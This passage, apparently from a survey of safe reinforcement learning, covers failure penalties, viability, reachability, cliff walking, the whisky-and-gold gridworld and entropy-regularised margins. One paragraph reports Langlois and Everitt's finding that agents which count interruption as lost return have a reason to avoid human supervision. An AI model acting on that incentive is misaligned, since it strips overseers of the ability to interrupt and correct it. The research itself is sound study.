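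Both effects appear in a small example that Massiani and colleagues solve exactly. A robot drives along a shelf one unit long at 0.2 units per second. It loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, and if it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per second during a fall that lasts one second. Starting from the near edge, the robot loses 5 by driving to the far end and gains 1 by falling, so with almost no discounting the penalty has to exceed 6. Discounting is set by a time constant $\tau$, with rewards shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 every $\tau$ seconds. The threshold is about 4,400 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 59 at $\tau = 0.2$. It reaches its lowest value, about 4.2, near $\tau = 1.5$, then rises back towards 6 as $\tau$ grows. The formula gives the true minimum in this example, but in general it only gives a penalty that is certain to be enough.

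The necessary penalty depends just as much on how the designer rewards the task. The paper's numerical example is a crude model of a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for sitting at the target position, any positive penalty makes the value function safe. Designers rarely use rewards that sparse, because they give the agent so little guidance. The paper's other two rewards look sensible but require much larger penalties. When the satellite earns 1 for being near the target at any speed, it can collect reward while moving quickly towards failure, and the penalty has to reach 111. The third version subtracts reward for moving fast and for using the thruster, which makes some viable states less rewarding and raises the necessary penalty to 136.

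### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent keeps a margin from the edge of the viability kernel. Once the penalty is above the threshold, values inside the kernel no longer depend on it, so raising it further does no harm but also cannot lower the value of a state at the edge. The ledge agent that never slips therefore keeps to the edge row. A margin has to come from something else, such as the entropy regularisation that Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues later added for this purpose.

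The dynamics also have to be deterministic. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to carry over to noisy systems if there is still a set of states from which the agent can avoid failure regardless of the noise. On the slippery ledge, the agent can be certain of not falling only if it stays on the ground and never crosses, so the theorem cannot be used to choose between the rows. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties in such cases to pull the agent away from the best policy for the task.

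A less obvious assumption is that there is a limit on how long failure can take. Smooth physical models often violate it. For example, a pole whose motor is too weak to bring it back upright can take arbitrarily long to fall if it starts close enough to the point of balance. Massiani and colleagues reply that such predictions seldom match real machines. This is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend on an engineer's judgement about the model rather than on the model itself.

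Finally, the theorem applies only to an exact optimum. A neural network adjusts its estimates for many states at once, so errors in its estimates for safe states can affect those for unsafe states, and vice versa. Whether any finite penalty is then large enough is an open question. The theorem also does not cover failures during training, which *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* addresses.

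In practice, a huge penalty can also hinder learning, because an agent that receives it early may stop exploring. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents that receive a penalty of 1 or 1,000 each time they leave the safe set. For the simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, the penalised agents started from a policy that could already follow the flight path, partly to avoid poor early exploration. The sensible choice is therefore probably the smallest sufficient penalty, but for most real systems nobody can calculate it.

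### Allowing a small risk

Many designers would accept a small chance of failure to get a task done. The natural framework for this is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping a separately measured quantity at or below a fixed limit. Forbidding failure entirely is the special case in which that quantity is the risk of failure and the limit is zero.

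Penalties work when the allowed risk of failure is zero, but they don't always work when it is higher. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example of two states, one safe and one failed. In the safe state, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or leave for the failed state, for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1 and the allowed risk is 0.01. The risk is discounted too, so if the agent leaves with probability $\theta$, its risk is $0.1\,\theta$. Under the best policy within this limit, the agent leaves with a probability of 10%.

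With a penalty $p$ in place of the limit, the agent maximises

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

If $p$ is below 10, the bracket is positive and the agent always leaves. If $p$ is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10 the bracket is zero, and every value of $\theta$ is equally good. The 10% policy is now among the best, but so are the policy that always fails and the one that never takes the reward. No penalty singles out the policy the designer wanted. (The calculation counts one choice only. If the agent chose again at every step, the permitted probability would be about 9.1%, but the tie at a penalty of 10 would remain.)

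A well-known duality theorem for constrained decision processes guarantees that there is a penalty for which the right policy is optimal, though other policies may be optimal too. In the example, this penalty is 10, and a learning algorithm can solve the penalized problem correctly by finding one of the other optimal policies instead of the right one.

The best policy under a risk limit generally has to be random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. A penalty can make a random policy optimal only by giving the safe and fatal actions exactly equal value, and then it can't determine how often the agent should choose each. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because the agent then faces an ordinary decision process restricted to viable states and the actions that keep it in them.

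### Penalties in a noisy world

If noise makes some risk unavoidable, a designer can still ask for the policy with the lowest possible chance of failure. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that guarantees such a policy whatever the rewards for the task. They consider tasks without discounting that end at either a goal or a failure, and propose the formula

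$$\text{penalty} = (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

with $R_{\min}$ itself as the penalty if that is more severe. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest task rewards. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest expected time to reach an end, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It compares every pair of policies and takes the smallest difference. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

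The paper's simplest example has a goal two steps from the start and a failure state one step away, with a reward of −1 per step. Without noise, the diameter $D$ is 2 and the controllability $C$ is 1. The penalty must be greater than 2, since otherwise failing earns at least as much total reward as reaching the goal. If each action at the start has the other's effect a quarter of the time, and the final step to the goal also fails a quarter of the time and has to be repeated, the diameter is still 2, but the controllability drops to 0.5 and the formula gives 4. A direct calculation shows that any penalty above 2.33 is enough.

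So the formula is a safe overestimate here, although the 2023 paper presents it as the exact boundary. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) corrected this in a new version of *ROSARL*, where the diameter and controllability only bound the smallest sufficient penalty. They also prove that estimating that penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

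The ledge example shows why the numbers can become so large. If the ledge is only four rows wide, a penalty of about 13,000 is enough to move the agent to the innermost row. The formula gives more than 100,000, because it uses the length of the whole journey instead of the two extra steps. With a penalty that large, the agent keeps the widest margin available, however much time that adds. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its policies are very risk-averse and suggests smaller penalties for less serious failures.

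Since neither quantity is easy to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated, and whenever it fails, it replaces the reward with the lowest minus the highest. This assumes a controllability of 1. In a noisy world, repeated failures reduce the lowest estimate, which makes the next penalty larger.

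They first tested this with Q-learning on a small grid containing lava, where a random action replaced the agent's own on a quarter of its steps. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and the results are averages over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty was a good compromise. In a noisier grid, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often because it started right next to the lava.

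The harder test was simulated navigation in Safety Gym, a set of robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot had to reach a goal while avoiding several hazards, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps, the team compared their method with three others. One was TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The other two were designed for constrained problems and had their cost limit set to zero. They were a version of TRPO that adjusts a penalty during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep within the limit at each update. All three learned short, risky routes with high returns and kept colliding. The team's method, TRPO with their learned penalty, collided far less often but had lower returns. In a separate task with one large hazard, averaged over five runs, adding noise made little difference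 to the failure rate of the team's method.

This is good evidence that a penalty of 1 was too small for the task and that the constrained methods did not make up for it. It is weaker evidence for the learned penalty, because none of the three competitors was plain TRPO with a larger penalty chosen by hand. The method also did less well when episodes continued after a collision, which violates its assumptions. The robot still hit fewer hazards than it did under the competing methods, but it struggled to collect reward. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the same rule, the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. They stress that it works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

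Noise can also shape the policy in less orderly ways. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) finds a "safe zone" in the optimal values near catastrophic states, but also a "hail Mary" region, named for desperate gambles. A Q-learning agent with no model of its environment reproduced both after 500,000 episodes, while taking random actions on half its steps. Its values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 or above. Q-learning does not factor the agent's own exploration into its values, so the caution in the safe zone cannot be a response to those random actions.

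### Routes from control theory

Control engineers usually look for the safe set first and worry about the task afterwards. In *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, each state gets a value equal to the closest the system will ever come to failure if it does its best to stay away:

$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi}\; \inf_{t \ge 0}\; d(s_t)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the failure set, negative inside it. Take the car at 30 metres per second with a barrier 60 metres ahead. Under full braking it stops 3.75 metres short, so its value is 3.75. With the barrier 50 metres ahead, it hits, and the value is zero or less. The viable states are those with a positive value. Unlike a return, this value depends only on the worst moment, so a long pleasant drive cannot compensate for the crash at the end of it, and there is no penalty to choose.

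A *control barrier function* does a similar job with a local test. It is a smooth function $h$ that is zero or more exactly on the chosen safe set, and wherever $h$ is zero, some action must be able to stop it from falling. For the car, one can use the gap minus the braking distance:

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $x$ is the distance to the barrier. When $h$ reaches zero, full braking shortens the gap and the braking distance at the same rate, so $h$ stays at zero until the car stops at the barrier. The driver may do anything at all while $h$ is positive.

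Massiani and colleagues prove that a safe value function contains the same information. If every state outside the kernel has a lower value than every state inside, a cut-off between the two groups identifies the kernel, and under some smoothness conditions the value minus the cut-off is itself a control barrier function. The main practical difference is that computing a reachable set or designing a barrier function usually takes a good model or a lot of computation, while a penalty needs neither and works with ordinary reinforcement learning. With a penalty, however, the guarantee depends on a threshold that the engineer probably can't calculate and an optimum that the agent may not reach.

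An engineer who already knows the safe set can use it as a *safety filter*, which replaces any action that would take the agent out of the set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that training behind such a filter need not make the learned policy worse, and recommends training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. On tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, its filtered agents committed no violations during training and, once trained, performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. This fits the observation that the zero-risk problem is an ordinary decision process inside the kernel. Because the filter removes the fatal actions, the agent doesn't need a penalty to learn to avoid them.

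*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings together constrained decision processes and Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, and lets an adversary choose the disturbances. A state then counts as viable only if the agent can avoid failure forever, whatever the adversary does. This standard is sensible for a gust of wind with a known maximum strength. On the slippery ledge, however, no row would be viable, because an adversary could make the agent slip at every step, and an agent two rows inland would count as no safer than one on the edge.

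## Experiments on why some agents keep a margin and others do not

A theorem about the best policy does not establish which policy a learning program will find. Two agents can train on the same grid with the same rewards and learn different routes, one right beside the danger and the other well away from it. Most of what researchers know about why this happens comes from worlds of a few dozen cells, where they can calculate the best policy, then change one line of a program and observe the effect.

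### Cliff walking

The best-known of these worlds is cliff walking, a textbook exercise on a grid four cells high and twelve wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, and every move goes where the agent sends it.

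In the textbook experiment, a Q-learning agent and a SARSA agent both explore by taking a random action on 10% of their steps. A random action is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each step. The ledge in the earlier example had the same slip rate, but here the slips come from the agent's own exploration instead of the ground.

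Q-learning learns the shortest route, right along the edge. SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. While both agents are still exploring, SARSA's return settles near −25 per episode and Q-learning's near −50, because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off. Calculating the returns from the rules gives much the same picture:

| Route | Steps, no random actions | Average return with 10% random actions |
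|---|---|---|
| Edge row | 13 | about −50 |
| Middle row | 15 | about −21 |
| Top row | 17 | about −22 |

The routes along the middle and top rows score so similarly that an agent learning from noisy samples could settle on either. About 3 points of the loss on each route are unavoidable because the start cell borders the cliff. Without random actions, the routes rank by step count, so Q-learning's route, the shortest, is the best of the three. Q-learning has therefore found the right route for an agent that never explores, but the agent following it still takes random actions.

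### The term that makes the difference

Written out in full, SARSA's update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Q-learning uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the state the agent reached, and $a'$ is the action it takes there. The rules differ only in the middle term, where SARSA uses $a'$ and Q-learning uses the best action.

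Suppose the agent has just moved into an edge cell six steps from the goal. If it made no mistakes after its next action, going right would be worth −6, going up or left −8, and stepping off the cliff −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for the walk back from the start. Q-learning moves its estimate for the previous step towards −1 − 6 = −7. On 37 passes out of 40, SARSA does the same, because the next action is to the right. On one pass in 40 the next action is the fatal one, and SARSA moves its estimate towards −114 instead. Averaged over all passes, SARSA's target is about −9.8. This lower estimate then reduces the estimate for the next cell back, and so on along the edge, until SARSA's estimate for the edge row as a whole is lower than its estimate for the detour.

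A variant called Expected SARSA replaces the value of the sampled action $a'$ with the average value of all actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each. It keeps SARSA's advantage on the cliff and learns more steadily, because its estimates no longer jump whenever the agent picks the fatal action. If the weights come from a policy that always takes the best action, the average is just that action's value and the rule becomes Q-learning. The route the agent learns therefore depends on which policy supplies the weights.

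The margin therefore lasts only as long as the random actions do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that SARSA converges to the values of the exploring policy if exploration continues at a fixed rate, and to the optimal values if exploration fades to zero while the agent still tries every action often enough. On the cliff, a SARSA agent whose exploration fades will return to the edge, which is the best path if nothing else can push it off. The same dependence on exploration explains the example in *On-Policy Learning*, where more exploration reversed the agent's preference between going up and going right. The slides for UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) say the agent goes right because it could receive a reward of −100 in the state above.

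The update rule matters much less when the environment causes the slips. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses a cliff world in which every sideways move along the edge row has a 20% chance of sliding the agent into the cliff. An agent crossing ten such cells has only an 11% chance of surviving, so even the route with the best average return runs one row inland. Three risk-averse algorithms learned a longer route that stays even farther from the cliff.

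Agents do not always keep a margin on slippery ground. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the slip probability is 2% on the edge row, 80% on the middle row and zero on the top row, and a fall gives a reward of only −30. Q-learning accounts for these slips but still favoured the edge, presumably because the small risk of a fall there reduced its expected return less than crossing the middle row twice would have. In the same world, two risk-sensitive methods switched to safer routes when their caution setting was high.

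### Whisky and gold

In cliff walking, the agent is equally likely to take a random step in every cell, and only the damage from that step varies. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test worlds from the AI company DeepMind, includes the opposite case, in which a state does no damage itself but makes bad actions likely. In its whisky and gold environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 per step, with at most 100 steps. Drinking from a flask of whisky on the way earns 5, but from then on the agent takes random actions 90% of the time.

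No action in this world is strictly fatal. A drunken agent may still reach the gold by chance, but it will probably take a long time and may run out of steps. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so it can learn separate values for the sober and drunken versions of each cell.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network agent built around Q-learning, for a million steps. They ran it from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Before drinking, the agent explored on 20% of its steps. With its usual Q-learning update, Rainbow learned to drink the whisky. When they replaced only that update with SARSA's, it learned to walk around the whisky. The test does not apply to their policy-gradient agent, A2C, because A2C does not explore by swapping in random actions and so has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

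The Q-learning agent often moved randomly while drunk, but its update rule does not account for this. In each drunken cell, the rule uses the value of the best action, as though the agent were about to take it. This values the cell as the start of a straight walk to the gold, so drinking the whisky appears to add 5 points with no drawback.

For this test, Leike and colleagues had to switch off a feature that Rainbow normally includes. The feature adds up the rewards from three steps, rather than one, before using an estimate of later rewards. Those three rewards come from the agent's actual behaviour, so they reflect some of its stumbles. They report that turning the feature on is enough for the agent to soon learn to avoid the whisky, even though the rest of the update is still Q-learning's.

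They gave the explanation that most textbooks give for the cliff-walking task, that the SARSA version is on-policy and the Q-learning version is off-policy. This turned out to be wrong as a general rule, although it fits both experiments.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treat the whisky as one case of a wider problem. A policy picks an action, and something then changes it before it takes effect. The cause might be a worn motor, a safety device that blocks certain moves, a human supervisor, or the drink. They describe this with a *modified-action* decision process, which adds one ingredient to the usual set of states, actions and rewards:

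$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary decision process it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy, and they call the behaviour that results from the modification the empirical policy.

Researchers use several mathematical objectives to define what a learning algorithm should find, and in an ordinary decision process all of them lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt examine three of these objectives and prove that they can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

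The most direct objective is *reward maximisation*, which selects whichever policy collects the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and shifting towards the ones that score well, regardless of why. The scores come from what actually happened, so they reflect every modification, and the objective still selects the best policy for the actual environment.

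Another is *Bellman optimality*, the equation behind Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{b} Q(s',b)\Bigr]$$

The equation does not contain $P_A$, so its solution is the best policy for a world without the modification, whatever the modification is. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to this solution, provided the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often. Adding random actions, the usual way to meet this condition, may not work because the modification can block those actions too.

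The third objective, *policy value*, is the one behind SARSA. It is ambiguous because its equation needs a next action, and the action sampled from the policy may differ from the one the agent executes. The version Langlois and Everitt call virtual SARSA uses the sampled action, while empirical SARSA uses the executed one. Both are on-policy, since both follow the current policy and learn about it. But virtual SARSA converges to the same values as Q-learning and ignores modifications just as completely.

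Empirical SARSA's values accurately reflect modifications after the current step, but it picks the action with the highest value as if that action were certain to be carried out. Its objective may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with three actions in which the modification applies only if the policy is completely certain to choose the third. The third action looks best until the policy is certain to choose it, so the policy cannot settle.

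| Algorithm | On-policy? | Modifications it takes into account | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | None | Drinks |
| Virtual SARSA | Yes | None | Drinks |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | Those after the current step | Avoids |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | All | Avoids |

The last column gives the results of their own whisky experiment. They shrank the grid to four cells by two, which makes learning easier, and compensated by making the whisky impair the agent more. After a drink, a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, and 80% of the random actions go down or left, away from the gold. For each algorithm, either all the final policies drank the whisky or none did.

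In this grid, walking around the flask takes five steps, for a return of 45. Going through it takes three, for an apparent return of 52, which is the figure Q-learning and virtual SARSA use. But even an agent that acts as well as it can while drunk needs about 90 more steps on average to reach the gold, so it often runs out of time. SARSA succeeded on the cliff and with the whisky because it used executed actions, which in those experiments happened to coincide with being on-policy.

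The cliff result fits the same scheme. If the policy is defined as always taking the best-looking action, and exploration as interference with it, a virtual version of SARSA is Q-learning and walks along the edge. Ordinary SARSA treats exploration as part of the policy, so it learns a path farther from the edge.

Whether an agent accounts for modifications to its actions also matters for human oversight, since an agent that counts interruption as lost return has a reason to avoid it. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, the algorithms that behaved well around the whisky behaved badly around interruptions, and vice versa, so neither kind of update is right for both.

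They suggest a partial solution, in which the agent records the action it chose instead of the one it executed. The staggering then looks like a property of the world. For a drunken agent, "right" becomes an action that usually leads somewhere else, as it would on slippery ground, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. The designer can therefore decide case by case which disturbances the agent should learn about. This works only if the modification depends on nothing except the state and what the policy would do in it.

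In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the modification does depend on the whole policy. A supervisor checks the policy and, if it fails, forces an action that reduces the reward by 3. Q-learning and virtual SARSA both ended with policies that always failed the check, and their reward averaged −2.6. Empirical SARSA averaged 0.6, and the evolution strategy averaged 2.7, the most the task allows. The reward in this task is deliberately flawed, and Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be the most useful because their repeated failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

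The limitation of empirical SARSA is clearest in a task with a single choice among three options, worth 1, 0 and −1. The modification inverts the agent's preferences, so the more probability the policy gives an option, the less likely the agent is to get it. An agent that strongly favors the best option almost always gets one of the other two. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA learned to favor the best option and averaged −0.46, while choosing at random would have averaged 0. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst option and averaged 0.55. Using executed actions did not help empirical SARSA, because the task ends after one step and there are no later modifications to account for.

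Langlois and Everitt also ran REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on this task. It did worst, with an average of −0.54. Its update raises the policy's probability of choosing rewarded actions, but on this task that makes those actions be executed less often. It behaved unlike any of the other methods, and Langlois and Everitt leave a full account of why to future work. Policy-gradient agents normally learn from returns that include their own missteps, but this result suggests that the argument holds only while the executed actions resemble the ones the policy prefers.

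### A margin without any falls

SARSA learns to stay away from the cliff because its random steps sometimes take it over the edge. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues show that an agent can learn to keep a margin even when it cannot fall, as long as it is rewarded for keeping many actions available.

Their agents use entropy regularisation with temperature $\alpha$. The test world is a fenced version of the cliff, with three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row and the whole right-hand column as the target. Every step before the target carries a penalty of 1. The fence removes the action that leads into the cliff, so cells beside the cliff have three actions and all the others have four.

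The entropy of a choice among $n$ actions is at most $\ln n$, which is 1.39 for four actions and 1.10 for three. A step beside the fence can therefore yield up to 0.29 less entropy than a step elsewhere, which reduces the agent's reward by up to $0.29\alpha$. At a temperature of $\alpha = 4$, which Massiani and colleagues use in one of their examples, the loss is up to 1.15 per step, more than the penalty for taking a step.

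The loss spreads backwards in the same way as the loss from a fall. With entropy regularisation, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp\!\bigl(q(s,a)/\alpha\bigr)$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the value of each available action. If there are $n$ actions and each is worth $q$, this comes to $q + \alpha \ln n$, so a state with fewer safe actions is worth less even if each of them is just as good. Moves towards the fence then have lower values, and the agent makes them less often. Its choices in the neighbouring cells become less even as a result, which reduces the entropy available there too. The effect fades with distance.

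At low temperatures, the agent's most likely path passes close to the cliff. At higher temperatures, the path stays farther from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. When only entropy counts, an agent starting on the left heads for the top left corner and stays away from the target. An agent starting on the right heads for the target, where all four actions remain available.

Adding up the number of safe actions along a route, using the grading from *A Learnable Safety Measure*, can miss differences in risk that entropy regularisation captures. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two routes, one of which passes through a state with an extra action that leads to a place with few options. That action counts as safe and makes up for the state's other shortcomings, so the two routes score equally, even though a random misstep is more likely to end badly on one of them. Entropy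 regularisation distinguishes the routes because it measures how widely the agent spreads its choices and takes into account where those choices lead.

### Two simulated robots under disturbance

Staying away from a fence is useful only if the distance protects the agent against something. To test whether it does, Massiani and colleagues trained agents in two simulations without outside disturbance, then disturbed them after training. For each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, they trained 25 agents with soft actor-critic and ran each one for 100 episodes at every level of disturbance. In these tests, the agents always chose their most likely action, and the experimenters disturbed it by adding a random amount.

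The first robot is a pendulum that starts upright, with a motor at its base. The reward is highest when it leans at 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold it there. If it falls beyond 90 degrees, the episode ends with a penalty of 90. Without entropy, the best policy is to lean the pendulum as far as the motor can support, at the edge of the viability kernel. At higher temperatures, the agents held the pendulum closer to upright.

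The second is the hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. Falling ends the episode with a penalty, which is 500 in the paper's main text but 300 in its list of settings. This table gives the share of episodes without a failure. Noise of 1.0 means a random push of up to 1.0 in either direction. The pendulum's motor accepts commands between −2 and 2, and the hopper's joints accept commands between −1 and 1.

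| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

In the pendulum experiments, an agent trained at a temperature of 0.1 almost always fails under a disturbance that never topples one trained at 0.5. None of the agents met the disturbance in training, so they cannot have learned its effects from experience. The agents trained at 0.5 had learned to stay in states where a wrong push does less harm.

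The hopper shows the same trend with much more scatter. At a temperature of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, the success rates of the 25 agents had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some must have succeeded often and others rarely. At the highest temperature, the hopper failed in 11% of episodes even without noise, more often than at 0.8. Massiani and colleagues attribute the scatter to training runs that ended in poor solutions. They present the link between entropy and resistance to noise as an empirical finding and leave a proof to later work.

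These agents complicate the on-policy explanation further, because soft actor-critic learns a margin even though it reuses old data.

### What the caution costs

Keeping a margin lowered the returns of the agents in the table. A more upright pendulum is farther from the rewarded angle. The hopper's gait became smaller and slower as the temperature rose. At high temperatures, some training runs produced hoppers that still moved slowly forward, while others produced hoppers that stood still for the whole episode, collecting the reward for being upright but not the reward for moving.

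The success rates record only whether the robot avoided falling, so a hopper that stands still counts as a success even though it makes no progress on the task. The high success rates at high temperatures are therefore partly due to robots that stood still. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour available, and warn that if the only path to a goal is inherently risky, too high a temperature can keep the agent from ever taking it.

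Raising the temperature always changes the agent's objective, because random choice becomes worth more relative to the task. The resulting overcaution differs from the kind a huge failure penalty can produce, since in a world without noise, raising the penalty above the sufficient level leaves the best policy unchanged.

High temperatures can also undermine safety itself. Without the fence, only the failure penalty keeps the agent off the cliff, and an entropy-regularised policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal one. The ratio of the probabilities of a fatal and a safe action is

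$$\frac{\pi(\text{fatal})}{\pi(\text{safe})} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{q_{\text{safe}} - q_{\text{fatal}}}{\alpha}\right)$$

For the fatal action to be a thousand times less likely than the safe one, its value must be lower by 6.9 times the temperature, which is 6.9 at a temperature of 1 and 27.6 at a temperature of 4. Any fixed penalty is too small at a high enough temperature, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

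The theorem that a finite penalty rules out avoidable failure therefore holds here only in a weaker form. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty brings the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level, and that when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in every viable state is safe. Above that threshold, an agent that always takes its most likely action after training never fails, at least in a world without noise. In their cliff world, entering the cliff does not end the episode, and the agent keeps earning entropy at the bottom. The two robot simulations end when the agent fails, so it also loses all future entropy. This loss acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature.

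Designers often reduce the temperature during training so that the agent explores widely at first and less later. Massiani and colleagues advise against this if the agent has to withstand disturbances, because it removes the reason for keeping a margin. SARSA's reason for keeping a margin from the cliff also disappears as its exploration fades.

Another form of regularisation shows that caution and adaptability can come at the expense of skill. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, were looking for a model of human limits on attention and memory. They gave SARSA an extra cost for choosing actions that are specific to the current state:

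$$\hat r = r - \beta\,\bigl(\ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln p(a)\bigr)$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. An agent that mostly moves right incurs a small penalty for moving right and a larger one for an unusual move that only one particular cell requires. Unlike entropy regularisation, which pulls a policy towards an even spread over actions, this penalty pulls it towards the actions the agent takes most often.

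In cliff walking, agents with a higher $\beta$ had simpler policies and lower returns. Wu and Sims also use the cost in each state to predict how long a person would need to choose an action there. When they raised $\beta$, the predicted times fell towards the minimum over much of the grid but stayed high on the narrow path above the cliff, where the agent still had to choose its actions precisely.

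They then changed the hazards every 100 episodes, using 20 related grids with three deadly monsters in different places. Agents with a higher $\beta$ lost less when the layout changed, because they had relied less on the details of the old one. They also ended up with lower returns in each new layout, because their simpler policies were less able to find the best way past that grid's dangers.

### From small worlds to large ones

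Researchers can identify causes more easily in small environments. Virtual and empirical SARSA use the same grid, rewards and exploration, and differ only in where one action in the update comes from, yet only one of them drinks. In the fenced cliff, Massiani and colleagues could rule out the risk of falling as the cause of the margin, because falling was impossible. Researchers can rarely isolate a cause this clearly in a large system, where changing the update rule also changes how fast the agent learns, what it explores and which experience it collects.

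This result is hard to carry over to robots and neural networks because the convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning and SARSA assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent with a table of a few dozen cells can come close to this, but a robot cannot, and the action it tries least often may well be the fatal one. An agent that uses a neural network has to generalise from the actions it has tried to those it has not, and the proofs do not cover how it does so.

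In Leike and colleagues' lava world, an agent learns to cross a bridge over a lake of lava and is then tested with the bridge shifted by one cell. Rainbow and A2C both solved the training version, but their average returns in the shifted version were −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped against the same wall until time ran out. They had learned which cells to avoid in one layout, which was of little use once the lava moved. The test was hard because the agents had trained on only one layout, but a margin that depends on exact positions would be of little help on a road.

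Even in these tiny worlds, the neural-network agents needed a lot of tuning before they reliably collected the reward they could see. Leike and colleagues regard the gridworlds as minimum checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in one of them is unlikely to do better in a more complex environment, but passing proves very little, because the gridworlds leave out every problem that comes from complexity. Researchers have since tested language models in some of the same gridworlds, but these models start with knowledge from text about things like cliffs and whisky, which agents that learn a table of values lack.

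The hopper is the most realistic of these experiments, and its results are the least consistent. The effect had the same direction in the jointed robot as in the grid, but its size varied greatly between training runs. No one could have predicted from the grid results which hoppers would walk cautiously and which would not walk at all.

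## Comparisons with agents that copy demonstrations

The agents in those experiments learned by acting, so they could learn to stay away from dangerous states by falling or by running short of safe actions. A cloned policy learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and makes its own mistakes only after training. Theorists who study copying have mostly asked how quickly those mistakes add up.

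### Why small errors compound

Suppose a clone earns 1 for every step it stays on course along a route of $H$ steps. In states that the demonstrator visited, it picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. A wrong action takes it somewhere that the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case it never finds its way back. An error on the first step then costs $H$, an error on the second costs $H-1$, and so on, so the expected loss is at most

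$$\varepsilon\,\bigl[H + (H-1) + \cdots + 1\bigr] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon H^2$$

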